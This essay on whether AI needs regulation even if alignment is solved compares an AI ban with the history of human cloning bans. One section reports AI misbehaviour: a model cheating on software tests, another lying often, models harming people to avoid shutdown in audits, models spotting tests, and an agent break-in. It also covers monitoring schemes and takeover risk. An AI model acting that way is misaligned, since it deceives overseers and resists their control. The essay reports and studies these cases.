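Barten argues that regulation is necessary however hard it is, because one aligned AI would not stop the next developer from building an unsafe one. He sees three ways to prevent a catastrophe in the long run. The first aligned AI could carry out a pivotal act. Regulation could keep dangerous AI away from anyone who would build or run it unsafely. Defense could also prove stronger than attack, so that aligned AI systems protect people from unaligned ones indefinitely.

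Barten observes that the leading labs don't appear to be planning a pivotal act, and he expects attack to beat defense. He concludes that this leaves only regulation, even if alignment is solved. He also argues that the rules that would restrict advanced AI to a few approved labs are nearly the same as the rules that would deny it to everyone. If governments can enforce the first, they can enforce the second, and people would then be safe for as long as the rules held, whether or not anyone solved alignment. He would leave alignment research to the industry, which would have to prove that its systems are safe.

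Most of the disagreement is about defense. One critic argued that an AI aligned well enough to run industry and security could expand so quickly, including into space, that any later AI would start too far behind to catch up. The aligned AI could also find software flaws before attackers did, and physical barriers and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases. Barten replied that people would have to permit such an expansion and would probably find it frightening. He also thought an AI might become able to seize power well before any AI could build industry in space. If the critic is right, one aligned AI might protect everybody, and Barten's conclusion doesn't follow.

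Another critic doubted that any state could enforce such rules permanently, and feared that a state able to do so would use its surveillance to crush dissent. Barten expects democracies to survive such surveillance. He adds that the ban he wants would not be permanent and would cover only systems whose developers can't show that they are safe.

Barten makes a good case that alignment is insufficient unless defense wins, but regulation could be necessary and still be more than governments can manage. How hard it is to regulate depends on whether alignment has been solved. Until it is, governments have to hold back every developer, for as long as that takes. Once a safe method exists, most developers would have reason to use it, and governments would have to deal only with those who refuse.

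### A worked comparison

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose ten developers each build a superintelligence, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of a safe outcome. The chance that all ten are safe is 0.95¹⁰, about 60 percent. Now suppose a moratorium has a 5 percent chance of collapse each year. The chance that it lasts twenty years is 0.95²⁰, about 36 percent.

Both calculations describe a small risk repeated many times. With twenty developers, the chance that all are safe also falls to 36 percent, and with fifty it falls to about 8 percent, which illustrates Barten's point. The risk to the moratorium builds up over time in the same way, making it more likely than not to collapse within fourteen years.

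| Change in the assumptions | Chance that all developers are safe | Chance that the moratorium lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% |
| Failures are correlated | 75% if half of each developer's risk comes from one shared flaw; 95% if all of it does | 48% if the moratorium is equally likely to be sturdy (1% risk a year) or fragile (9%) |
| Three developers instead of ten | 86% | 74% if the ten had contributed equally to the risk of collapse |
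| A halt of five years instead of twenty | 35% if less preparation cuts each developer's chance to 90% | 77% |

Correlation improves both figures, but the improvement for alignment is partly illusory. If failures are independent, some safe systems will nearly always remain to help against an unsafe one. If all systems share one flaw, there is a 5 percent chance that none are safe. Correlation therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe if a single unsafe superintelligence is enough to cause one, but increases it if safe systems could contain an unsafe one.

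The 60 percent chance that all ten developers are safe and the 36 percent chance that a moratorium lasts twenty years don't show that alignment is easier. The first figure relies on a generous estimate of 95 percent for each developer. At 80 percent, the chance that all ten are safe is only 11 percent. The second figure applies only if a moratorium exists. If there were a 10 percent chance of getting one, the chance of getting it and keeping it for twenty years would be under 4 percent. The two failures also have different consequences, since a collapsed moratorium restarts the race and an unsafe superintelligence could kill everyone.

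### Why the two efforts need each other

A shorter halt is easier to maintain but leaves developers less prepared, so the value of a halt depends on what researchers do during it. For this reason, Carlsmith treats restraint and alignment research as complements. He thinks a few years of international restraint is a real possibility but doubts that it could last for decades, so someone has to make progress on alignment while it lasts. Even if AI systems do most of that work, the time they have still matters. He concedes that someone highly confident that only a ban of several decades could save humanity would be right to concentrate on the ban, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident.

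David Manheim, replying to Krueger in *Treaties, regulations, and research can be complements*, similarly writes that treaties and regulation are not substitutes, since they address different kinds of problems, though they rely on some of the same capacities and both can benefit from research. Barten's critic on defense thought the biggest obstacle to a ban was doubt about misalignment, so research that demonstrated the danger might do more than anything else to change governments' minds. Barten disagreed. In his experience, people readily believe an AI could be misaligned but struggle to believe it could soon be powerful enough to take over.

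The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines regulation and alignment work in a scenario called Plan A. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Developers first set independently trained AI systems to monitor one another. They then build honest systems about as capable as top human experts and put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. If the problem remains unsolved, the pause can continue. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if all this happened, he would expect roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

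Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a reply from Soares, who admires the plan but expects the alignment part to fail. Soares thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers and then press ahead. He hopes the attempt would at least convince governments to switch to a full shutdown, which he thinks "has a shot". Plan A treats a shutdown as unstable and hard to win support for. Both sides want AI development to slow down, but they disagree about how long it would have to stay slow, largely because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

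### How well alignment works so far

The evidence from 2025 was more encouraging than many researchers had expected. According to Leike, several models from early in the year behaved badly, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o3, which lied often. Anthropic's best overall measure is an automated audit in which one AI tries to make the model misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another AI judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Some targeted training data almost eliminated one kind of misbehavior, harming people to avoid a shutdown.

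A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. After Anthropic removed the data, the model recognised fewer tests and also misbehaved less, which is some reassurance that the progress was real. Leike still calls the audit very imperfect and describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. His team made little progress in 2025 on supervising difficult tasks that have no clear right answer.

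Some researchers drew optimistic conclusions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought existing methods would be enough. He argues that progress is gradual enough for developers to fail many times and learn from it. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that an early prediction by pessimists has failed, since today's AI looks much more like a crowd of humans than a ruthless optimiser.

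*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) found in the spring that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. The break-in by OpenAI's agents happened that July. An audit covers only the situations the auditor tries, and good average behavior is not very reassuring when developers run many agents on long tasks.

This record weakens the forum argument, because aligning current systems no longer looks impossible. It gives much less support to the view that regulation is unnecessary. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell believes safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it unless the law requires them to, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standard for nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has written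 that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. He expects many current methods to fail once models are far beyond human ability.

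## How human cloning came to be banned

People who think governments could restrain AI often cite human cloning, which the 2023 open letter listed first among technologies that society had already paused. There is no worldwide ban on human cloning, only national laws, a European treaty and a non-binding United Nations declaration, and many countries have no law on the subject. Even so, there is no good evidence that anyone has cloned a person.

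### One method with two uses

The bans mostly concern a technique called somatic cell nuclear transfer. A scientist replaces an egg's nucleus, which holds almost all of its DNA, with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell. If the egg begins to divide, it becomes an embryo with the same nuclear genes as whoever supplied the body cell.

In reproductive cloning, a doctor places a cloned embryo in a womb to develop into a baby. In research cloning, or therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in the laboratory for a few days and then destroy it to extract stem cells, which can grow into any kind of tissue. They hoped to grow replacement tissue that a patient's immune system would accept because it carried the patient's own genes.

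Cloning to produce a baby and cloning for research use the same procedure until someone either implants the embryo or takes it apart, as the law professor Alexander Capron stressed in *Placing a Moratorium on Research Cloning to Ensure Effective Control* (2002). *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) adds that for people who believe human life begins at fertilisation, research cloning is reproductive too. Almost every government wanted to prohibit cloning to produce babies, and most of the legal history is a dispute about whether to prohibit research cloning as well.

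### The reaction to Dolly

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Her creators failed about 250 times before succeeding. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely recalls in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that when the news broke in February 1997, governments rushed to ban human cloning or to announce that they had already done so, although nobody had yet tried to clone a human.

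President Bill Clinton told federal agencies not to spend money on cloning human beings. He could do this at once because it needed no vote in Congress, but it changed little. An order Clinton gave in 1994 and a law Congress passed the following year already barred the use of federal money to create embryos for research. Private clinics and companies, which were the most likely to try cloning a baby, did not depend on federal money.

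Clinton also gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of outside experts, 90 days to advise him. The commission recommended keeping the funding ban, asked private laboratories and clinics to comply with it voluntarily, and supported a law against cloning a child. It wanted any such law to expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. The commission opposed cloning a child mainly for safety reasons, since the technique was highly experimental and the child could not consent to the risk.

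The legal scholar Richard Epstein thought even this was too hasty. His *A Rush to Caution* (1998) recommends watchful waiting, because a hurried law could do more harm than good. He observed that the safety objection would fade as the technique improved, but that people would press the religious and ethical objections harder. A temporary ban could therefore become permanent for different reasons.

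### What the bans consist of

The only binding treaty devoted to human cloning comes from the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. The Council's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to create a human being with the same nuclear genes as another, living or dead. It needed only five ratifications to take effect, so no single country could block it. But it binds only the countries that join, and any of them can leave with a little over three months' notice.

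Langlois counted 23 parties to the protocol among the Council of Europe's 47 member states. Turkey ratified it in November 2017, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2019), which brings the total to at least 24. A country must join the parent convention on biomedicine before it can join the protocol. Britain and Germany have never signed that convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025), but both have restricted cloning through their own laws.

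Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001 after a lawsuit exposed a gap in its law. The government had assumed that its fertility regulator could stop reproductive cloning by refusing licences. *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* explains that the Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed all cloning of embryos, went to court to argue that the existing law did not cover embryos made without fertilisation. A judge agreed in November 2001. According to the UK government, this left the regulator unable to enforce a ban. Within weeks, Parliament passed the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, which made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created in any way except fertilisation. Research cloning remained legal with a licence.

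Other legislatures tied their bans to the method used to make Dolly, so a cloner who found a different method might escape them. Canada avoided this problem by prohibiting the creation of a human clone "by using any technique".

The United States has no federal law against cloning a human being. Both parties opposed it, and members of each introduced bills within a year of the news about Dolly, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Opponents of abortion wanted to ban all cloning of human embryos, and objected that a law against only implanting cloned embryos would in effect require scientists to destroy them. Supporters of the research would not vote for a total ban. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, the House of Representatives passed a total ban by 265 votes to 162 in 2001 and passed it again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it.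 In 2007 the House rejected a bill to ban only reproductive cloning, by 213 votes to 204.

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. Its authority to do this was doubtful. Carmody (2000) argues in *Borrowing Trouble* that cloning doesn't fit the legal definition of a drug, a medical device or a biological product, and that by regulating cloning the FDA would be taking sides in a moral dispute. Some states passed their own laws. By 2015, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*, seven prohibited all human cloning and ten prohibited only reproductive cloning. More than half of the states had no law on the subject.

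Counts of countries with bans vary, partly because some laws ban cloning explicitly and others need interpretation. During the UN talks, UNESCO found 21 countries with explicit bans on reproductive cloning and eight more that interpreted their existing laws as banning it, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*. *Variations and voids* (2004), a survey of thirty countries, found a total ban in Spain, a temporary one in Russia and no law in Thailand. An undated tally in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* lists about 46 countries with bans, less than a quarter of the world's countries. The number is probably higher now, since China, which the tally does not name, made it a crime in 2021 to implant a cloned embryo.

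### The United Nations talks

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning. The General Assembly agreed without a vote (UN General Assembly, *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings*, 2001). A treaty looked achievable because no government was defending reproductive cloning.

The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists the sponsors of two rival drafts that existed by 2003. Costa Rica, the United States and more than 40 other countries wanted a treaty banning all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others wanted one that banned reproductive cloning and let each country choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. The first group feared that a narrow treaty would imply approval of research cloning, while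 the second would not give up research that some of its members already allowed.

| Date | Body | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Legal Committee | Postpone the subject for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Legal Committee | Recommend a declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly | Adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

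Iran proposed the postponement on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, hoping that more time would produce agreement. The United Nations reported that day that Belgium supported the motion, despite having to shelve its own draft, because it thought a vote on either draft would be divisive. The General Assembly later shortened the delay to a year. In November 2004 the committee gave up on a treaty and began work on a declaration without legal force.

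The declaration calls on states to ban human cloning of every kind "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. A government that thinks research cloning is compatible with both can read this as permitting it. The ambiguity won some votes and lost others. Russia supported the text but hoped that countries would leave room for research cloning. Britain voted against it because readers could take it as a call for a total ban. Norway already prohibited both reproductive and research cloning, but voted against the declaration because it lacked consensus.

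The 84 countries that voted in favor were fewer than half of the UN's 191 members. The New Atlantis describes them as having ratified the declaration, but they only voted for it, and it created no obligations to ratify. According to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), Germany's representative supported the text but said it was "not a day to celebrate". Afterwards Britain blamed the failure on countries that would not let others permit research cloning. The United Nations recorded that Costa Rica blamed a small group that had rejected any mention of human life.

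UNESCO reopened the question in 2008. A working group of its bioethics committee recommended a treaty that year, advised against one in 2009 and recommended one again in 2010. By then Germany, which had helped to start the UN talks, preferred to leave things as they were. In 2011 some committee members wanted to vote on the group's final statement, but the chair refused because the committee had always worked by consensus. Langlois reports that governments became more favorable to a ban in 2015, though this led to no practical progress.

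### Capron's case for a moratorium on both

Capron argued in 2002 that the United States could not prevent reproductive cloning unless it also paused research cloning. He proposed a moratorium of three to seven years on making any cloned human embryo. *Stop, Think, but Don't Ban Cloning*, a November 2001 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, made a similar proposal, with a term of five or ten years.

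His practical argument was that the hard part of cloning a baby is making a healthy embryo. The people promising cloned babies probably lacked the skill to do this, but a fertility clinic could implant an embryo that a research laboratory had made. Someone might steal an embryo from a laboratory, and embryos had already been misused in the loosely regulated American fertility business. A woman might also agree to let scientists clone her for research, then change her mind and claim a right to carry the embryo. Once she was pregnant, no court would order an abortion to enforce the ban.

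Capron also thought a moratorium could pass. Opponents of embryo research would get a complete halt, and supporters would get an expiry date and a chance to reopen the question when they had better evidence. He expected the halt to do little to slow medical progress, because scientists still had years of work to do with animals and with stem cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment.

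Congress did not adopt the compromise, so research cloning stayed legal in much of the country. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon, a state with no cloning law, became the first to make cloned human embryos that yielded stem cells. Other laboratories soon repeated the work. Capron had predicted that leaving laboratories free to clone embryos would lead to cloned babies or at least serious attempts, but Greely found no sign that anyone had tried to implant such an embryo. Capron treated Britain as a special case because its regulator knew how many embryos existed and what became of them. Strict licensing was therefore an alternative to his moratorium, but the United States had no such system.

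He was closer to the truth about what a moratorium would sacrifice. A five-year moratorium from 2002 would have ended in 2007, six years before Mitalipov's success. Also in 2007, scientists first turned human skin cells into cells that behave like embryonic stem cells. These cells offer most of the benefits expected from research cloning, without the need for eggs or embryos.

### Attempts to clone a person

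Several people announced that they would clone a human being. Richard Seed, a physicist, said he would open a clinic for it, but seems to have done nothing. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, promised a clone within two years. Both later said they had started pregnancies, but neither announced a birth.

The Raëlians, a religious group that believes aliens told it to clone people, founded a company called Clonaid and ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the FDA stopped them. Clonaid then moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It refused to let anyone test them, supposedly to protect their privacy, and few people believed its claims.

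Better-qualified scientists found even the first steps difficult. In 2004 and 2005 a South Korean team under Hwang Woo Suk reported that it had cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them, but the work turned out to be fraudulent. Mitalipov's team used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its research. It obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007, but couldn't turn the embryos into baby monkeys.

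In January 2018 a Chinese team under Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu reported the first monkeys cloned by this method. About 80 embryos led to six pregnancies and two live births, about the same success rate as in earlier cloning of other animals. Capron quotes a worldwide total from 2001 of 267 live births from 9,391 cloned embryos of sheep, cows, goats, pigs and mice, or a little under 3 percent, and many of those animals had severe abnormalities.

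### He Jiankui and heritable gene editing

Some of the laws that restrict human cloning also restrict heritable gene editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that the child could pass on. The convention behind Europe's cloning protocol forbids changes to the genome of a person's descendants, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*. New South Wales' *Human Cloning for Reproduction and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003* makes heritable changes a separate offence. In 2008, the UK Parliament replaced its cloning act with a law that lets doctors implant only embryos that came from fertilisation and have unaltered DNA, with an exception for preventing serious mitochondrial disease. This rule excludes both cloned and edited embryos.

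This restraint failed in 2018. That November, the world learned that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited human embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen points, and that two babies had been born from them. A third was born some months later. At the end of 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The 2021 law that made it a crime in China to implant cloned embryos also covers edited ones.

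Governments did not relax their rules. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) presents a survey of 106 countries, 96 of which had a relevant law or policy. Seventy-five of them prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it.

Commercial pressure has grown since then. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, set out to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million, and its backers include Altman of OpenAI. The company says it wants to establish whether editing can be safe before anyone uses it to make a baby. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two allied organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium. A clause in annual US spending bills,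 first passed in 2015, restrains the start-ups by stopping the FDA from considering applications to implant edited embryos. Congress must renew the clause each year, which gives companies a regular opportunity to lobby against it.

### Why nobody has cloned a person

Until 2013 the main obstacle to human cloning was biological. Human embryos made by nuclear transfer stopped dividing after a few days at most, so the laws of the late 1990s prohibited something that nobody could do. The failure of Antinori, Zavos and Clonaid to clone a person is therefore weak evidence that the laws worked.

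Cloning a person now looks possible but inefficient. A clinic that did as well as the team that cloned monkeys would need about 40 embryos and three pregnancies for each birth. It would have to recruit many egg donors and surrogate mothers, which would be expensive and hard to keep secret.

There is also little reason to clone a person. Capron thought that very few people would need cloning to have a genetically related child. From 2007, researchers who wanted matching stem cells had an easier source, and ambitious scientists could turn to gene editing, which promised to improve a child rather than copy an adult. Companies clone pets, livestock and polo ponies, but the markets are small. Greely is less sure that demand explains the record. There are still grieving parents, scientists who want fame and billionaires who want to live forever, and he finds it a mystery that none of them has even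 announced a plan in recent years.

Disgust must have had some effect, especially among scientists and doctors. Leaders in science and medicine rarely want to outlaw a technology, but they supported criminal penalties for reproductive cloning. Mitalipov's team could make cloned embryos but did not try to implant them. However, public disgust was just as strong around 2000, when several people were promising clones, so it can't be the whole reason the announcements stopped. Professional disapproval also did not stop He Jiankui, who had an easier technique and expected other scientists to admire him eventually.

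It is harder to tell how much the laws themselves contributed. The FDA closed a laboratory, though lawyers doubted it had the authority to, and He Jiankui's prison sentence may have frightened others. But many countries never banned cloning, and Clonaid showed how easily a determined group could move somewhere more permissive. The bans probably most affected established scientists and fertility clinics, which had the necessary skills but also licences, funding and reputations to lose. Few of them wanted to clone a baby anyway, so the laws have never been tested against many capable people with a strong reason to break them.

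## Whether the cloning bans are a guide to AI

Advocates of restraint use cloning in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Human cloning became feasible, and some people wanted to do it.
2. There was no world government to stop them.
3. Most countries forbade it anyway.
4. Almost nobody has seriously tried it since.

They conclude that the world can turn down a technology without a global police force.

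Two of these premises are overstated. The known bans cover perhaps a quarter of the world's countries, and the United States has no federal one. Cloning a person has looked feasible only since about 2013, so the restraint has lasted about thirteen years rather than the nearly thirty since Dolly. The conclusion still holds, because one example is enough to show that something is possible. How far the example applies to AI depends on why people held back from cloning and whether they would have the same reasons to hold back from AI.

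### Technologies the world has turned down

People were once very sure that human cloning was coming. *The myth of technological inevitability*, by the media scholar Dave Karpf, collects predictions that the technology magazine WIRED published between 1997 and 2002. Richard Seed, a physicist who planned a cloning clinic but never opened it, wrote there in 1998, "If I don't do it, someone else will." A cover story in February 2001 predicted that someone would clone a human within twelve months. Seed's sentence is close to the first premise of the tech-first argument, and Altman wrote much the same about AI to Musk in 2015. Karpf thinks that people who call a technology inevitable are avoiding the question of whether it is worth having.

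His explanation of why the predictions failed is less useful for AI. Cloning a person would have taken a whole research team, and every member would have risked a career by deceiving the university's ethics board. He adds that private investors seldom pay for basic science until a product is in sight. Frontier AI has plenty of private money, and its researchers work for companies that want the research done.

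Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, made a more general case for restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that people have pursued slowly, or not at all, because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes human cloning, nuclear power, geoengineering and a lot of medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills about 500,000 people a year. Economic pressure to develop a technology can be weak even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

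Grace also thinks countries often arrive at the same policy separately, because they have similar interests or because anyone who breaks the norm loses standing. In her view, people wrongly picture coordination as a treaty that every country signs and would secretly like to break. The history of cloning fits her account well, since governments acted one at a time after Dolly, and nobody rushed to take advantage when the United Nations failed to agree on a treaty.

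Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger disputes that only something drastic, such as a worldwide police state, could stop AI for long. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), he imagines telling someone in 1978 that no nuclear power plant begun after that year would be running in the United States until 2023. That person might have predicted a nuclear war or an economic collapse. Instead, regulators added requirements until new plants cost too much to build, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger thinks something similar could happen with AI.

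He expects little of the work to move abroad. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation crushes such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. The countries most willing to ignore international rules also tend to lack the capital, skilled people and reliable courts that new industries need. Copying an existing technology is much easier, so he thinks governments can prevent an invention more easily than its spread. He acknowledges that the bans on frightening technologies that worked took a concerted effort, and most of the global pauses he knows of have lasted about 50 years.

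### Money and military power

Nuclear power is an imperfect precedent because people could burn coal and gas instead. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that a technology is easy to restrain when a substitute works about as well. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there. They think the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them.

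They accept that human cloning is "a genuine counterexample", but think it is a weak one because its benefits come slowly. A country that cloned its best scientists or soldiers would wait about twenty years for the clones to grow up, and longer for any real advantage over its rivals, whereas a company with a better AI model can sell it the same week.

Barnett had made a similar point two years earlier. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) describes a very long halt as a serious possibility and probably a bad idea. A reader asked him how many human clones had ever been born in a world without a police state. Barnett replied that several well-funded companies were already trying hard to build AI as capable as people, and that he didn't think cloning had ever had comparable efforts behind it. The reader answered that eugenics had been popular in polite society until the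 Nazis came along. That shows an idea can lose its respectable supporters, but the supporters of eugenics had not put billions of dollars into cloning, and it took the crimes of the Nazis to change their minds.

The history of cloning supports Barnett's objection. Clonaid and a couple of fertility doctors had far fewer resources than an AI company, and established firms never joined them. Heninger's best reply is that the profits of advanced AI were only a promise when he wrote. Officials hear such promises about every new technology and have no way to tell which ones are true. This was a fair point in 2023 but is weaker now that AI companies earn a lot of money from products that officials use themselves.

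Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, shows that a technology can be stopped despite large benefits. By his rough figures, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. But the benefits would be spread worldwide, so no company or country would earn more than a fraction of them. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show real resistance to temptation. He expects AI developers to find it easier to keep the value they create.

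However, superintelligence may have a substitute. People could keep using today's systems and build more specialised ones, much as medical researchers lost interest in cloned embryos after finding another source of stem cells. Carlsmith discusses one such proposal, which would give up AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability, and develop "tool AI" instead. He thinks these tools could provide many of the benefits, but guesses that people would give up more than the plan's supporters hope.

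The military value of superintelligence is also less clear than that of a bomb, because it might destroy its owner. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two players, each with ten units of wealth, choose whether to build a weapon. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed if either player builds. If the rival holds off, a player now loses one unit on average by building and nothing by holding off. If the rival builds, the player loses six units on average by building too and ten by holding off. Each player now does best to copy the other, so if both hold off, neither has a reason to build.

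The numbers are made up, and if the chance of destruction were much lower, the game would become an arms race again. In practice, the outcome depends on what governments believe about the danger. A defense ministry that expects a superintelligence to obey it will want one, whereas nobody had to persuade defense ministries to go without cloned soldiers.

### Disgust and definitions

The public rejected human cloning before anyone could do it. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* describes opposition in opinion polls as consistent and overwhelming, and notes that cloning children is not part of any respectable research agenda. Part of the public's disgust came from the mistaken idea that a clone would be a copy of a person. Still, it meant that a scientist who tried cloning would lose the respect of colleagues even without a law against it.

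AI companies, by contrast, recruit from the best universities, and people use their products every day. Barnett doubted that many people felt disgust at GPT-4. The same reader suggested that people might feel it once AI-controlled robots could do their jobs. That is possible, but anger about jobs could produce laws that protect jobs without restricting the development of superintelligence.

Scientists can make a line of research taboo themselves when a field is young. Climate researchers largely avoided geoengineering until Paul Crutzen, a prominent chemist, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold, which shows how easily one respected person can end a taboo. Korzekwa doubts that such a taboo would work for AI, since the field is already large and many people have built careers in it.

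Accidents can change opinion too. Opponents of nuclear power and of risky medical trials still cite disasters from decades ago. Korzekwa warns that the public's reaction is hard to predict or steer. After Chernobyl, for example, many people wanted to abolish nuclear power rather than build safer reactors.

A cloning law can ban a specific act, placing a cloned embryo in a womb, though some cloning laws still left gaps. An AI law is harder to write because nobody can say in advance which training run would produce something dangerous. The usual solution is to regulate large amounts of compute, but chips have many harmless uses. Korzekwa points out that inspectors will recognise a half-built nuclear power plant but may not be able to tell whether a data center is training an AI or updating a search engine.

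### Where AI looks easier to restrain

Thousands of ordinary fertility clinics could be tempted to clone someone, and the pregnancies would look like any others. Only a few companies could train a frontier AI model today, because doing so takes a vast number of specialised chips, in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. Heninger notes that at several stages of the supply chain, only one company or a handful in the world can do the most advanced work.

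Moving abroad would be harder as well. Clonaid could leave West Virginia for the Bahamas because it had so little to move. An AI company would need a new data center and a supply of chips, and its employees' own governments could still act against them. Heninger gives the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, whom the United States put on trial even though he had also moved his business to the Bahamas.

A halt might also become easier to maintain once it had begun. Before about 1970, nuclear power became cheaper as companies built more plants. Then regulation and protest cut the number of new plants, the industry gained less experience, and nuclear power stayed too expensive to compete in many places. Regulators had reason to be cautious, since they would be blamed for an accident but get little credit for a plant that ran safely. Heninger expects a long pause to slow algorithmic progress in the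 same way, as investors and researchers move to other industries. Korzekwa is less sure, because developers may be able to make dangerous AI more capable without selling it.

These advantages last only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. Barnett thought in 2023 that it would eventually be possible to train human-level AI for about $1 million, whereas his impression was that cloning one person might cost tens of millions. Once the AI was trained, anyone with the files could copy it. His critic replied that governments need to control only large concentrations of chips at first, and would have stopped the development of better hardware by the time small concentrations became dangerous.

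MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further and restricts some research. MIRI reasons that because people learn from far less data than today's AI does, much more efficient training methods probably exist, and someone may find them. A ban on research would be much harder to police than a ban on large data centers, so it would lose much of the enforcement advantage that AI has over cloning.

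### What a single violation would do

If a clinic secretly cloned a baby, the child and the mother might suffer. The rest of the world would be about as safe as before, and governments could prosecute the clinic and tighten their laws. Roughly the same thing happened with heritable gene editing, where the norm against it survived He Jiankui's violation.

The harm from most technologies grows with how widely they are used. In Korzekwa's example, someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so a policy that prevents most of the plants removes most of the harm. But a single superintelligence might endanger everyone. Korzekwa concedes that if so, restricting AI as successfully as nuclear power was restricted would still not be good enough.

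The most important difference between cloning and AI seems to be how much it matters if a single group continues. Suppose a ban leads all but one of a hundred capable groups to give up. That would be an excellent result for cloning, but for superintelligence it might only cause a delay. The delay could still be valuable, and there are fewer groups to stop because only a few companies are capable. But a ban on superintelligence would have to be more effective than the cloning laws have needed to be, against people with much stronger reasons to break it.

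### Four other precedents

Cloning is only one case, and others resemble AI more closely. The table compares cloning with four of them and with superintelligence. The entries are rough judgements.

| Feature | Human cloning | Nuclear weapons | Gain-of-function research | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Small | Small | Small | Not yet clear | Moderate, with substitutes | Very large |
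| Military value | None for decades | Very large | Some | Uncertain | Little | Very large if it obeys |
| Capable actors | Many clinics and laboratories | A few dozen states | Many laboratories | Many laboratories | A limited number of manufacturers | A few companies, for now |
| Moral revulsion | Strong from the start | Strong after Hiroshima | Mixed | Some fear | Fear of skin cancer | Mixed |
| Defining the act | Fairly easy | Easy | Hard | Fairly hard | Easy | Hard |
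| Detection | Hard | Fairly easy | Hard | Hard | Easy | Easy for big data centers, hard for research |
| Harm from one violation | A few people | Up to a war | Up to a pandemic | Unknown | Very little | Possibly everyone |
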